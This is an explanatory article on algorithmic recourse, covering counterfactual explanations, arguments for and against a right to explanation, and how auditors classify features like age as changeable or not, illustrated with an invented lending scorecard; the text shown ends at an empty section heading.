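# Algorithmic recourse: whether people are owed a way to change automated decisions, and what to do about characteristics they cannot change

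## What is algorithmic recourse, and how does it differ from an explanation or an appeal?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to obtain a favourable decision from a given model by changing inputs within their power. A model here is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns a score or a verdict. Organisations use models to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview, insurance or a public service. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant, who then pays off a credit card, applies again and gets the loan. That applicant had recourse. Another applicant has no recourse if no change they can make would alter the result, and the lender will keep refusing them for as long as it uses the model.

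Recourse is a person's ability to improve the result of a decision through their own efforts. People often confuse it with an explanation, which gives the person information about the decision, or with an appeal, which asks someone to look at the decision again. An applicant may have either recourse or a clear explanation without the other, and someone with an excellent case for appeal may have no recourse.

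### How a model reaches a decision

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features, the items of information about a person that a model takes as input, such as income or age. As Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, the model converts these features into an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves applicants whose estimate is above a threshold. Wherever the lender sets the threshold, some people who would have repaid will be refused a loan and some who receive one will default. On their account, the lender has to make an ethical choice about how much of this error to accept.

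Their notation separates three decisions that are easy to confuse. Let y be the truth about the applicant (1 for someone who will repay, 0 for someone who will not), x the applicant's true features and τ the threshold. The "normatively correct" decision is y, which means lending only to those who will repay. The "epistemically correct" decision is to lend when p(x), the true probability of repayment among people with those features, exceeds τ. The actual decision is to lend when p̂(x̃) exceeds τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability and x̃ is the set of features the lender has on file. A poor estimate or an inaccurate file can therefore lead to a wrong refusal. Some mistakes remain even when the estimates are good and the files accurate, because a young applicant with a high salary and little debt may lose her job and default.

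A scorecard is about the simplest form such a model can take. Each feature earns points, and the total has to reach a pass mark. The lending scorecard below is invented and has a pass mark of 100.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 0; 25 or over: 20 |
| Share of credit limit used | over 60%: 0; 30 to 60%: 15; under 30%: 30 |
| Income | under 25,000: 0; 25,000 to 40,000: 15; over 40,000: 30 |
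| Late payment in the last 24 months | one or more: 0; none: 35 |

Three applicants, also invented, apply for the same loan. The points each one earns stand in brackets.

| Applicant | Age | Limit used | Income | Late payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23 (0) | 70% (0) | 30,000 (15) | none (35) | 50 |
| Ben | 40 (20) | 70% (0) | 30,000 (15) | none (35) | 70 |
| Cleo | 40 (20) | 20% (30) | 45,000 (30) | six months ago (0) | 80 |

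The lender refuses all three. Ana and Ben differ only in age, which accounts for the 20 points between them. Cleo earns the maximum on every line except the last.

Some real scores are nearly as plain. The German credit bureau SCHUFA now adds up points for twelve criteria to reach a total between 100 and 999. These replaced about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal, a law firm. A consumer with no payment disruptions on file earns 264 points for that criterion, while one who has just settled a disruption earns 100, rising to 152 after two years. Consumers can calculate the score themselves, according to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Around a quarter of the companies that used the bureau's older industry scores have switched, and SCHUFA expects about half of its customers to use the new score by the end of 2026.

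Unlike the invented score, the German score does not use age, origin, sex or name, according to a SCHUFA statement reported by Biallo (2026), a consumer finance publication. A bank also weighs the score alongside other data before deciding.

### Recourse as an ability

Later papers regularly cite the definition in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019), which describes recourse as a person's ability to "obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model" by changing features they can act on, such as income but not age or marital status. Because the model is fixed, the person has to make the changes. If a lender lowers its pass mark and so approves a rejected applicant, the lender has changed its policy and the applicant has not exercised recourse. The person's changes must also guarantee approval, not just improve their score.

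Ustun and colleagues describe a hypothetical person refused credit and list the changes that would each reverse the decision. The person could go from five credit cards to three, cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. They call such a list a "flipset". An empty flipset would mean that no change the person could make would reverse the decision.

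Whether the list is empty depends partly on the threshold, and a model can provide recourse at one cut-off but not at a stricter one. The highest possible total on the invented scorecard is 115, so a lender that raised the pass mark to 120 would reject every applicant, whatever they changed. Recourse can also exist but be unrealistic. Ustun and colleagues give the example of a model that would approve someone if their income rose from $50,000 to $1 million. They therefore recommend measuring how difficult the necessary changes are as well as whether they exist.

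Publishing a model does not guarantee recourse. Scorecards are linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and are among the easiest models to inspect. Ustun and colleagues show that even linear classifiers can leave people without recourse because of ordinary choices about which features to include. An applicant could check every sum on a published scorecard and still have no way to reach a passing total.

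Other researchers define recourse somewhat differently, and Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) collect several definitions in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*. One treats recourse as the set of changes a person can undertake, another as a systematic process for reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. They propose that a person achieves recourse by understanding the decision and acting accordingly, so an applicant who could get the loan but doesn't know how has not achieved it. Under the 2019 definition, that applicant has recourse and lacks only information. The 2019 definition is narrower, which has a practical advantage because an auditor can test a model for recourse before the lender has written to any applicant.

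Karimi and colleagues also mention the legal sense of recourse, which covers the steps that people or companies take to remedy legal difficulties. A complaint or a lawsuit is recourse in that sense, but in machine learning it would count as contesting the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

Research on recourse grew out of work on explanation, particularly a proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. In the paper's example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. More generally, a model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had taken other values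 and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant can understand such a statement without knowing the model's inner workings, and the lender need not disclose them.

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to serve three aims, which the income example illustrates. The applicant learns that income made the difference. If the lender had the wrong income on file, they have grounds to contest the refusal. If the figure was right, they can judge whether to apply again after a pay rise. An explanation serves this last aim only while the model stays the same, so Wachter and colleagues suggest freezing the model for that individual, or having the lender promise to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

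Finding a counterfactual reverses the usual procedure of machine learning. In training, a developer adjusts the weights of a model f until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, one holds the weights still and adjusts the person's data, looking for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term grows as the output moves away from the desired result y′, and the second grows as the altered record moves away from the real one, x. Raising λ step by step forces the output towards y′. To calculate the distance d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies across the population, then add up the results. This favours answers that alter only a few features, and it treats a change as small if people commonly differ by that much.

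The formula does not require that the person be able to make the change. Wachter and colleagues ran the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce models biased against black students. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the counterfactual for an average predicted grade was a score of 33.5 and being white. This shows that the prediction depended on race, but it is useless as advice.

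The student may still have had recourse, since a higher exam score alone might have been enough and the method did not check for that. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may point to something the person cannot alter even when a change they could make would also work, so they recommend offering several. Ustun and colleagues object that a method not limited to changes a person can make can never show that the person lacks recourse. Their own procedure searches only among changes the person could make. For linear classifiers, it either finds the easiest one that would change the decision or proves that none would. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this shift from what would need to change to what the person can change as a sharpening of the earlier idea.

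Karimi and colleagues argue that explanation and recourse also require different knowledge. They imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage, and who asks why and what she can do to get the loan in future. They restate her first question as what profile would have led to the loan, and her second as what actions would have produced that profile. Knowing how the model responds to its inputs is enough to answer the first, but the second requires knowing how the features affect one another in the world, because a person who raises her income will probably change her savings as well. Most of the methods they surveyed answer only the first question.

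### Justifying a model, changing the next decision, contesting the last

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, divide the purposes of explanation slightly differently. Their clearest examples come from hiring, such as a company that uses a model to screen CVs. Justification concerns whether the company should use the model, which depends on whether it is reliable, ignores race and gender, and performs equally well for different groups. These questions are about the whole population of applicants, and developers and the company are responsible for answering them, with expert help. Recourse concerns one applicant's next attempt. For example, an applicant learns that she would have reached the interview stage with one more internship, so she looks for one.

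Contestability is a person's ability to demand that a past decision be reviewed or revoked. Huang and Grote define it in terms of supplying the information needed to make that demand, and illustrate it with the case of Kyle Behm. Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers' screening software took into account. The resulting lawsuit alleged discrimination. Knowing that he would have been offered an interview with a better score would help support that claim, but he would also have to connect the low score to his illness and show that the illness had little bearing on the job.

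A successful challenge can cancel a decision, as if it had never been made, or replace it with a different one. Wachter and colleagues describe several forms the review might take. A person could make a new decision without the model, or make one after considering the model's output and the applicant's objections. A person could also check the data and rerun the model, or the model could run again with no human involvement.

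Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestability by whether the original decision was right. In recourse, the refusal was correct because the applicant would not have repaid, and the recommended change should lead her both to get the loan and to repay it. In contestability, she would have repaid, so the decision should be corrected. This distinction is useful for sorting methods, but applicants need not share its assumption about whether the refusal was right. Someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake may still pay down a credit card because a dispute would cost more or take longer, a possibility that Wachter and colleagues allow for.

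Researchers disagree about which evidence should succeed in a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues consider ordinary counterfactual explanations weak grounds. Learning that a nearly identical applicant would have passed suggests, at most, an error somewhere among similar cases. Sometimes there is no error, as when a lender properly approves an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old who cannot legally take on the debt. They give more weight to incorrect data, such as a court record belonging to someone else with the same name, provided that correcting the data would reverse the result. They also accept disagreement among equally good models, and relevant evidence that the model did not use. Huang and Grote are more willing to rely on counterfactuals, at least when the feature involved is one the decision-maker should not use. Part of the disagreement arises because Huang and Grote ask only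 for enough evidence to open a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would overturn the decision.

People also need different information to seek recourse than to contest a decision. Huang and Grote observe that the features most useful for contesting a decision, such as race, gender or age, tend to be hard to change, while recourse depends entirely on features a person can change. A single counterfactual is therefore seldom useful for both. For example, a job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview had they been three years younger cannot use that to improve their next application, but may have grounds to contest the rejection.

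## Why might people be owed a way to change a decision?

Nobody has a general claim to a loan, so a lender can refuse an applicant without wronging them. A duty to also give that applicant a way to reach a better decision therefore needs its own justification. The four main arguments in the literature are based on people's influence over decisions about their livelihoods, their ability to plan, the real options open to them, and their ability to stand up for themselves when dealing with institutions. These arguments support different duties. A lender might have to leave every applicant some route to approval, leave them a route that is not too burdensome, or only explain the refusal.

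Ana, the 23-year-old on the invented scorecard, has no recourse because of her age. If she paid her credit card down below 30% of its limit and raised her income above 40,000, she would still have only 95 points, five short of the pass mark. Ben, who is 40 but has identical finances, would pass just by paying down his card.

### Influence over decisions about one's livelihood

When Ustun, Spangher and Liu defined recourse, they also argued from autonomy that people should be able to change a model's decision about them. They reasoned that people should have some influence over decisions that affect their livelihoods, such as those about loans, job interviews and social services, and that a person without recourse has none.

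If this is right, lenders owe recourse to everyone they assess, whatever the obstacle, and Ana's lender has failed in its duty. But the premise about influence is too broad. A healthy person who is refused a disability benefit has no grounds for complaint, even though there is nothing they could sensibly do to qualify. Ana could also exert influence in other ways, by disputing the use of age, campaigning for a law against it, or going to a lender with a different model. To show that she should also be able to satisfy this lender's model, the argument needs a further premise about which obstacles a lender may put in an applicant's way. The argument is strongest where every lender uses the same model, because she then gains nothing by going elsewhere.

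Autonomy can also support a more modest duty to explain the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that rejects a patient's request because of a pre-existing condition. The patient cannot change the condition, but knowing the reason still helps them direct their own life, since they can look for another insurer or vote for changes to the healthcare system. On this view, Ana's lender should at least tell her that it refused the loan because of her age, so that she can look for a lender that ignores age.

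### Being able to plan

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) argues that recourse is a "modally robust good", an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good reliably provides some benefit across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Friendship is one of Pettit's examples. Someone might help you move house because they happen to be free that day, but a friend would help even if the day were inconvenient, so you can count on a friend before you know the date.

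With recourse, the benefit is getting a harmful decision reversed. An applicant who succeeds on the second attempt because the lender happened to relax its rules gets that benefit by luck. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people have recourse only if they know they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of situations.

1. A good adult life involves long-term plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family.
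2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of these steps.
3. It makes little sense to start such a plan without some assurance that a single refusal will not wreck it.
4. Recourse provides that assurance.
5. People who live under such decisions therefore have a strong interest in recourse, and the institutions that make the decisions should provide it.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano illustrate how the damage from one decision can spread with a 2007 study of New Jersey drivers whose licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. In the study, 42% of the drivers reported losing their jobs. Among those who lost a job, 45% could not find another, and 88% of those who did find one reported a lower income. Many households have no savings to absorb such a loss. The Federal Reserve Board found that 46% of American adults could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing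 or selling something. These figures support the premise that one refusal can undo a person's plans, though they don't measure how often recourse would have saved those plans.

Pettit's theory judges actions by their consequences, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a version of their argument for readers who start from duties instead. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, human dignity rests on people's capacity to choose their own goals and direct their own lives. People exercise that capacity through long-term plans, which recourse protects, so respect for dignity requires recourse. Both versions assume that planning depends on recourse, and both fail if that assumption is false.

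The claim is only partly true, because people can often plan around a rule they cannot satisfy if they know it in advance. A 16-year-old who knows that no bank will lend to anyone under 18 can plan accordingly. If Ana's lender published its scorecard, she could pay down her card now and apply on her 25th birthday, when she would have exactly 100 points. She could make this plan even though she would have no recourse today. If a scorecard deducted points from applicants aged 70 or over, waiting would never help a 72-year-old, but that applicant could plan to borrow elsewhere if other lenders used different rules. Planning depends at least as much on advance notice and stable rules as on being able to change a particular result.

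Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask for stability. They describe a student who learns the grade average required to enter a computer science course, spends a year retaking classes to reach it, and then finds that the university has raised the requirement. They suggest that advice should either remain valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date, and that anyone who meets its terms in time should get the promised result. Alternatively, the university could judge the student by the more lenient of the old and new rules, as happens in European criminal law when a law changes.

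Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also use "recourse" more broadly than Ustun and colleagues do, to include correcting false records, which they call appeal, as well as changing a person's real circumstances. Alfano (2023), in a later summary under the same title, illustrates the need for both with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that replaced manual checks for welfare fraud with an algorithm in 2016 and falsely accused nearly half a million people. Those people had no shortcoming to correct, and they struggled to get a human to listen. To be robust, recourse must also remain available to people who are ill or incapacitated. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and conclude that relatives or other representatives must be able to act for the patient.

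Their 2020 paper does not demand recourse for everyone. If even the easiest route is too burdensome, they would have the system say so and describe the route without recommending it. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight might qualify only after risky surgery, and recommending the operation would suggest that anyone who declined it was solely to blame for being rejected. An institution could count the people whose easiest route is too burdensome, and a high count would point to a need for structural reform. Under this approach, the system would tell Ana honestly that she has no feasible route, and the institution would include her in its count.

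Alfano later set a stricter standard, under which anyone who receives a significant negative decision from an algorithm should always get at least one way to reverse it that they could reasonably be expected to follow. A way that required different parents or a different national origin would not qualify. Ana's lender would have to change its scorecard to meet this standard, because the current one leaves her no such option. Alfano does not discuss what a lender should do when a characteristic that nobody can change does predict default, and the planning argument alone does not settle that question.

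Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also consider the objection that recourse distracts from the real problem, which is that a single refusal could be disastrous for so many people. Recourse may even add to their burdens by giving them more to do. They reply that a society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They also point out that privileged people already have recourse. For example, a rich driver pays a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and powerful parents get a child into university on a sham athletic scholarship. These examples show that the power to reverse decisions is unequal. But these people escape the rules, whereas recourse as Ustun and colleagues define it helps people satisfy them, so giving poorer applicants a list of changes to make would not give them what the rich have.

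### Having real options

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, apply the capability approach to recourse. This is a theory of well-being that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first developed. It distinguishes functionings, which are what people actually do or become, such as cycling to work or being educated, from capabilities, which are what they have a real opportunity to do or become. Someone who owns a bicycle and can ride it to work but prefers the bus has the capability to cycle to work without the functioning.

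A person can be formally permitted to do something and still lack the capability to do it. People differ in how much they can do with the same resources, because of disability, discrimination or their surroundings. Someone with depression, for example, may need more support than others to reach the same level of motivation. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien call these differences conversion factors, following Sen's tradition.

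One argument for recourse starts from the premise that people's well-being depends on their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do or be. Being able to obtain a favourable decision from a model is one such capability, so someone with recourse is better off in that respect than someone without it, even if they never use it. On this view, good advice about recourse expands what people are really able to do.

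Sullivan and Verreault-Julien derive several standards for such advice. The person must have the capability to carry it out. Without that capability they have no recourse, however small the change looks in the data. They should also receive several options that differ in substance, since the system seldom has enough information about them to pick the right one. Only 16 of the 60 recourse methods in a survey they consulted had any such requirement.

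The options should differ in how long they take, because a degree takes years and some parents can make certain changes only once their children are older. They should also require different resources, because the same amount of money or effort is a greater burden for some people than for others. But too long a list may make it harder to act on any of the options, so Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend testing with users how many to offer. If several options would work, the better ones also improve the person's wider opportunities, as more education or better health usually does.

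They disagree with Venkatasubramanian and Alfano about very demanding advice. They argue that a system rarely knows enough to judge that a route is too hard for a particular person, and that discouraging people may lead them to overlook options they could have managed. In practice the two positions are close, since Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would still show the applicant the route, with a warning.

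The capability argument is an incomplete case for a duty, because many capabilities would improve a person's life and a lender has no obligation to provide most of them. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say that they assume recourse is desirable and ask only what good recourse advice looks like. They also see no reason, from the applicant's side, to object to gaming the system, because a trick that gets someone a loan still gives them an option. Any reason to prevent gaming would have to come from the interests of others, such as the lender, and a full argument for a duty would have to weigh those interests.

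The standards help Ana even less. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use a case almost identical to hers as an example of an explanation that provides no recourse: an applicant learns that they would have got the loan if they were younger. Ana would need to be older, which is equally out of her control. The capability approach can count her position as a real disadvantage. But under this model there is no action to recommend to her, so only a change to the model would help. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien insist that offering recourse does not excuse designers from other ethical standards, which leaves room for such a change, though they do not argue for it.

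### Being able to advocate for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) defends a right to information. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and fired teachers could find nobody to explain the decisions. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

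Vredenburgh borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right limits what decision-makers may do, and it must meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept. She applies these conditions to explanations.

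1. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules.
2. Secret or very complex rules threaten this ability, especially in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. People need explanations of the rules in order to advocate for themselves.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
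5. People therefore have a right to explanation against such institutions.

To advocate for themselves, people need to know how to act to get the result they want, and to be able to hold decision-makers to account for past mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh argues that these two abilities depend on each other, because spending years qualifying for something is rational only if one can expect to get errors corrected along the way. She adds a third ability, having a say in the rules, as when a government agency asks the public to comment on a proposed regulation.

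These activities require different information. To plan ahead, an applicant needs the rule and a causal account of what people can do to satisfy it. To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, they also need the reasons that are supposed to justify it. If an employer rejects an applicant because of her credit score, she can hardly object effectively unless she knows that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, and that the score is a doubtful measure of it.

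Vredenburgh therefore demands information and help in using it, but does not demand recourse. This makes her argument easier to apply to Ana than the capability standards are. Ana would learn that her age lowered her score by 20 points and why the lender counts age at all. She could then challenge the decision, press for a different rule, or plan to reapply at 25.

However, one of Vredenburgh's premises seems to support a stronger conclusion. She holds that if people cannot avoid an institution, it exercises power over them legitimately only if they can conform their behaviour to its rules. She compares this with punishment, which is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by obeying the law. Explaining a rule about age does not enable anyone to conform to it. If the premise covers credit, it counts against the rule itself as well as against keeping it secret. A lender could answer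 that refusing a loan is not a punishment, and that benefits may depend on facts nobody chose. Vredenburgh does not pursue the point, since her subject is the information that fairness requires, but she says that when there are very few routes to something valuable, the best response may be to create more of them instead of giving people better advice about the existing ones.

### Objections to a right to explanation

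Critics of Vredenburgh's argument mostly object to the cost of explanations or question their usefulness. Taylor accepts that explanations have value but doubts that institutions can provide the kind people need. With complex models, it may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference. Even when it is possible, knowing the factor may not be enough. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it rejected her because she lacked a long loan history. To judge whether that is fair, she needs to know whether the bank treats loan history as evidence of responsible borrowing or uses it because it correlates with wealth. That is a question about reasons, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained.

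The difficulty shrinks if we ask the lender, which chose the features and can explain why. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually keep such reasons secret. But companies choose to keep them secret, and a duty to explain would require them to stop. Huang and Grote note that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce and, under certain conditions, identify factors that made a difference to the decision.

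Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions that use algorithms to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, likewise argue that defenders of such a right have no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy.

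Vredenburgh's argument avoids the double standard because it applies to any powerful institution, automated or not. Her opening example is Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge. She also points to existing duties to give reasons. British employers must explain a dismissal if the employee asks, and American creditors must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. These duties suggest that the burden is tolerable, at least for short explanations in terms of general rules. They are weaker evidence that the fuller disclosure Taylor has in mind would be tolerable too. Taylor thinks a change on this scale needs a correspondingly strong case, but not that its scale refutes the right.

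Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that is reason enough to act, whatever the explanation. Recourse fits this proposal because an auditor can count, without asking anyone for reasons, how many refused applicants have no route to approval. The count would include Ana, but she would learn nothing from it about her own refusal. Taylor also concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

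Karlan and Kugelberg go further and deny that there is a right to explanation in most cases. They consider explanations of single decisions, explanations of whole systems, and explanations that citizens might demand as a matter of public justification. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or worse than other ways of securing what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

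Vredenburgh's discussion of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, suggests a reply. Behm was able to file a formal complaint because a friend told him his test result and his father, a retired lawyer, saw what it might mean. Most applicants in his position would not have known they had grounds to complain. People who are refused without explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the rare cases, so rarity alone is a poor reason to withhold explanations.

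Robodebt also shows that errors can be systematic. The algorithm assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year, which made seasonal workers look as if they had claimed too much. According to Vredenburgh, once the method became public, people could correct mistaken debts without an individual explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that a competent audit would have found the error sooner. That is plausible for a fault in the method, but less so for a mistake in one person's file.

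Other critics doubt that ordinary people could use the explanations. Grote and Paulo (2025), as Huang and Grote report, argue that most people lack the combination of statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an explanation of an algorithm correctly. Vredenburgh accepts that people need help and thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates. She gives the example of Indiana's welfare system. Before the state automated it, claimants could call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Afterwards, as one state senator complained, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. An expert who sees many cases can also spot patterns of error that no single claimant could.

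The objection is also weaker against advice on recourse than against explanations meant to support a challenge. Huang and Grote point out that children aged about five to twelve learn to reason about how things might have gone differently. A person can follow advice to pay a card down below 30% of its limit without knowing any statistics, but judging whether a whole model is reliable still takes an expert.

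According to Huang and Grote's summary, Grant and colleagues (2025) and Dishaw (2025) both hold that an interest in self-advocacy is not enough to justify the right, which needs a more basic ground. Others have proposed different foundations. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base their case on trust. According to Taylor, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether those who hold it use it legitimately and with proper authority.

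Who can claim an explanation depends on why explanations are owed. Lazar's requirement protects the public as a whole, so a lender might satisfy it by publishing an account of its rules, even if it told Ana nothing about her own application. But Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision, so Ana would get an explanation of her own case.

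Vredenburgh concedes that the interest in self-advocacy arises from how modern institutions work and that its weight varies with social arrangements. If banks used different scoring models, for instance, a detailed explanation of any one would matter less. She also says that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process in which to use it. Her argument is therefore best read as supporting one part of a larger set of protections, and it is most convincing where a refusal has serious consequences and the person has few alternatives.

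Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right that people have no right to an explanation, some arguments for recourse would survive. A lender could still have a duty to build a model that leaves applicants a way to get approved, just as a building's owner could have a duty to install a ramp even if nobody is entitled to an explanation of the architect's reasoning. Applicants would need to know what they could do to get approved, but that is much less than an explanation of the system.

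### Whether the outcome is worth pursuing

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* raises a different worry, that work on recourse takes the goal for granted. Researchers start with a goal such as admission, credit or a job, and study how the person can reach it. By then, the institution has defined success, and the person may not have had a real chance to consider whether they want that goal.

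The paper takes the term opting from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that transform a person's life, are hard to undo, and close off other lives they might have led. A person opts when they face such a decision as their own, and drifts when they slide into it one small step at a time. According to the paper, AI systems can give people many options while steering them into drift. One example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to have made the qualification valuable, and then AI takes over much of the simpler work that new graduates used to do. Recourse advice could have a similar effect if it sent someone back to university for years to meet the criteria of a model that the employer might replace before they graduate.

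*The Illusion of Opting* proposes that systems should disclose what they cannot predict, fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and help repair the damage when a recommended path fails. Repair would include keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and giving people a second chance. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's proposal to honour past advice would similarly protect people who have already made the effort to follow it.

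The paper accepts that recourse remains necessary, and its objection is weak for much ordinary lending. Someone who wants a loan for a car to get to work had that aim before any model assessed them, and paying down a credit card does not transform their life. The objection is stronger in education and employment, where the recommended change may take years and alter what the person wants. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien prefer advice that improves people's wider opportunities, which partly answers it. A qualification that other employers also value will still be useful if the first employer says no again, whereas a course taken only to satisfy one company's screening model may not be.

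## Which changes can a person make, and how is age treated?

To tell whether a model leaves a person recourse, an auditor first has to decide which changes that person could make. People can pay down a credit card but cannot become younger, and many features fall between these two cases. A person can gain a degree but cannot lose one, and an old late payment may eventually stop counting without the borrower doing anything. The auditor's decisions about such features can determine whether a refused applicant appears to have recourse.

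### Searching for the easiest change

Ustun and colleagues write the search for recourse as an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here x is the list of the person's features, written as numbers, and f is the model, which returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An action a is a list of changes, one per feature, with a zero for every feature that stays the same. The sum x + a gives the person's features after the changes, so f(x + a) = +1 means that the model would then approve the person. The action set A(x) contains every action this person could take. It depends on x because a person's current features limit the changes they can make. For example, only someone with at least two credit cards can close two.

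The cost function assigns each action a number for its difficulty. This number is zero for doing nothing and never falls as a change gets larger. If the problem has a solution, it is the easiest action that would get the person approved. If it has none, the refusal is a fixed prediction, an unfavourable output that no action in the person's action set can change.

A failed search usually doesn't prove that no change would work, because a program that tries a thousand changes may miss the one that does. This can be proved for a linear model, where each feature adds its own amount to the total. If the person can change each feature independently, an auditor can set them all to their best permitted values at once. If the total still falls short, nothing else in the action set can succeed. When some changes rule out others, Ustun and colleagues use an integer programming solver, software that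 searches combinations of discrete choices and can show that none of them works. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

If the auditor leaves something the person could do out of the action set, the proof will be mathematically correct, but its conclusion about the person may be wrong. Ustun and colleagues therefore suggest setting generous limits on features such as income. Generous limits can make a model look better than it is, because some people will have recourse only through enormous changes, but the audit will rate those changes as very difficult.

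To measure cost in an audit, they look at how far each change would move the person in the ranking of the population, and take the largest move:

cost = max |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|,

where Qⱼ gives the share of people whose value for feature j is the same or lower. If the easiest action costs 0.25, the person cannot get approved without moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles.

Beretta's doctoral thesis, *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), explains that a plain numerical distance would be worse because it would treat a $700 monthly raise as equally difficult for someone earning $8,000 and someone earning $1,200. Percentiles deal with that problem, but Beretta points out that they still treat a rise in income as being as difficult as the equivalent fall, although losing income is usually much easier than gaining it.

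### Kinds of feature

Formally, a feature is immutable for someone if the action set allows no change to it. Ustun and colleagues call a feature conditionally immutable if this is true for some people but not others. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) add a class for features that change only as a result of something else.

| Kind of feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
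| Actionable | The person can deliberately change it in a way the model will register | Share of credit limit used |
| Conditionally immutable | It can change only in one direction, or only for some people | Holding a degree |
| Mutable but non-actionable | It changes as a result of other things, but the person cannot set it directly | Credit score |
| Immutable | No action of the person can change it | Age on the day of the application |

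People cannot raise their credit score directly, but they can pay off debts to improve it. A method would overlook this route if it treated the score as immutable, and would give useless advice if it treated the score as directly actionable. Karimi and colleagues also observe that if a feature is treated as immutable, its causes must be too. If race is immutable, for instance, a system cannot treat birthplace as changeable.

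Some of these classifications are moral judgements. A single applicant could get married, but Ustun and colleagues say a model's users should not consider marital status actionable. Other classifications are rough estimates. For a German credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues treated being unemployed and having a guarantor as changeable, but not owning a house or doing skilled work. Another auditor could reasonably decide that a person can train for skilled work, and might then find recourse where Ustun and colleagues found none.

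Ignoring the classes produces advice that few people can use. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) compared several methods on standard datasets, with rules that hold some features fixed and let others change in only one direction. One method, DiCE, generates a varied set of counterfactuals. On the German data, every DiCE suggestion would have changed the decision, but only 0.4% followed the rules, and just one applicant received a usable suggestion. The other methods found usable suggestions for at least 99% of the same applicants, so DiCE failed to find recourse that nearly all of them had.

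### When one feature is enough to deny recourse

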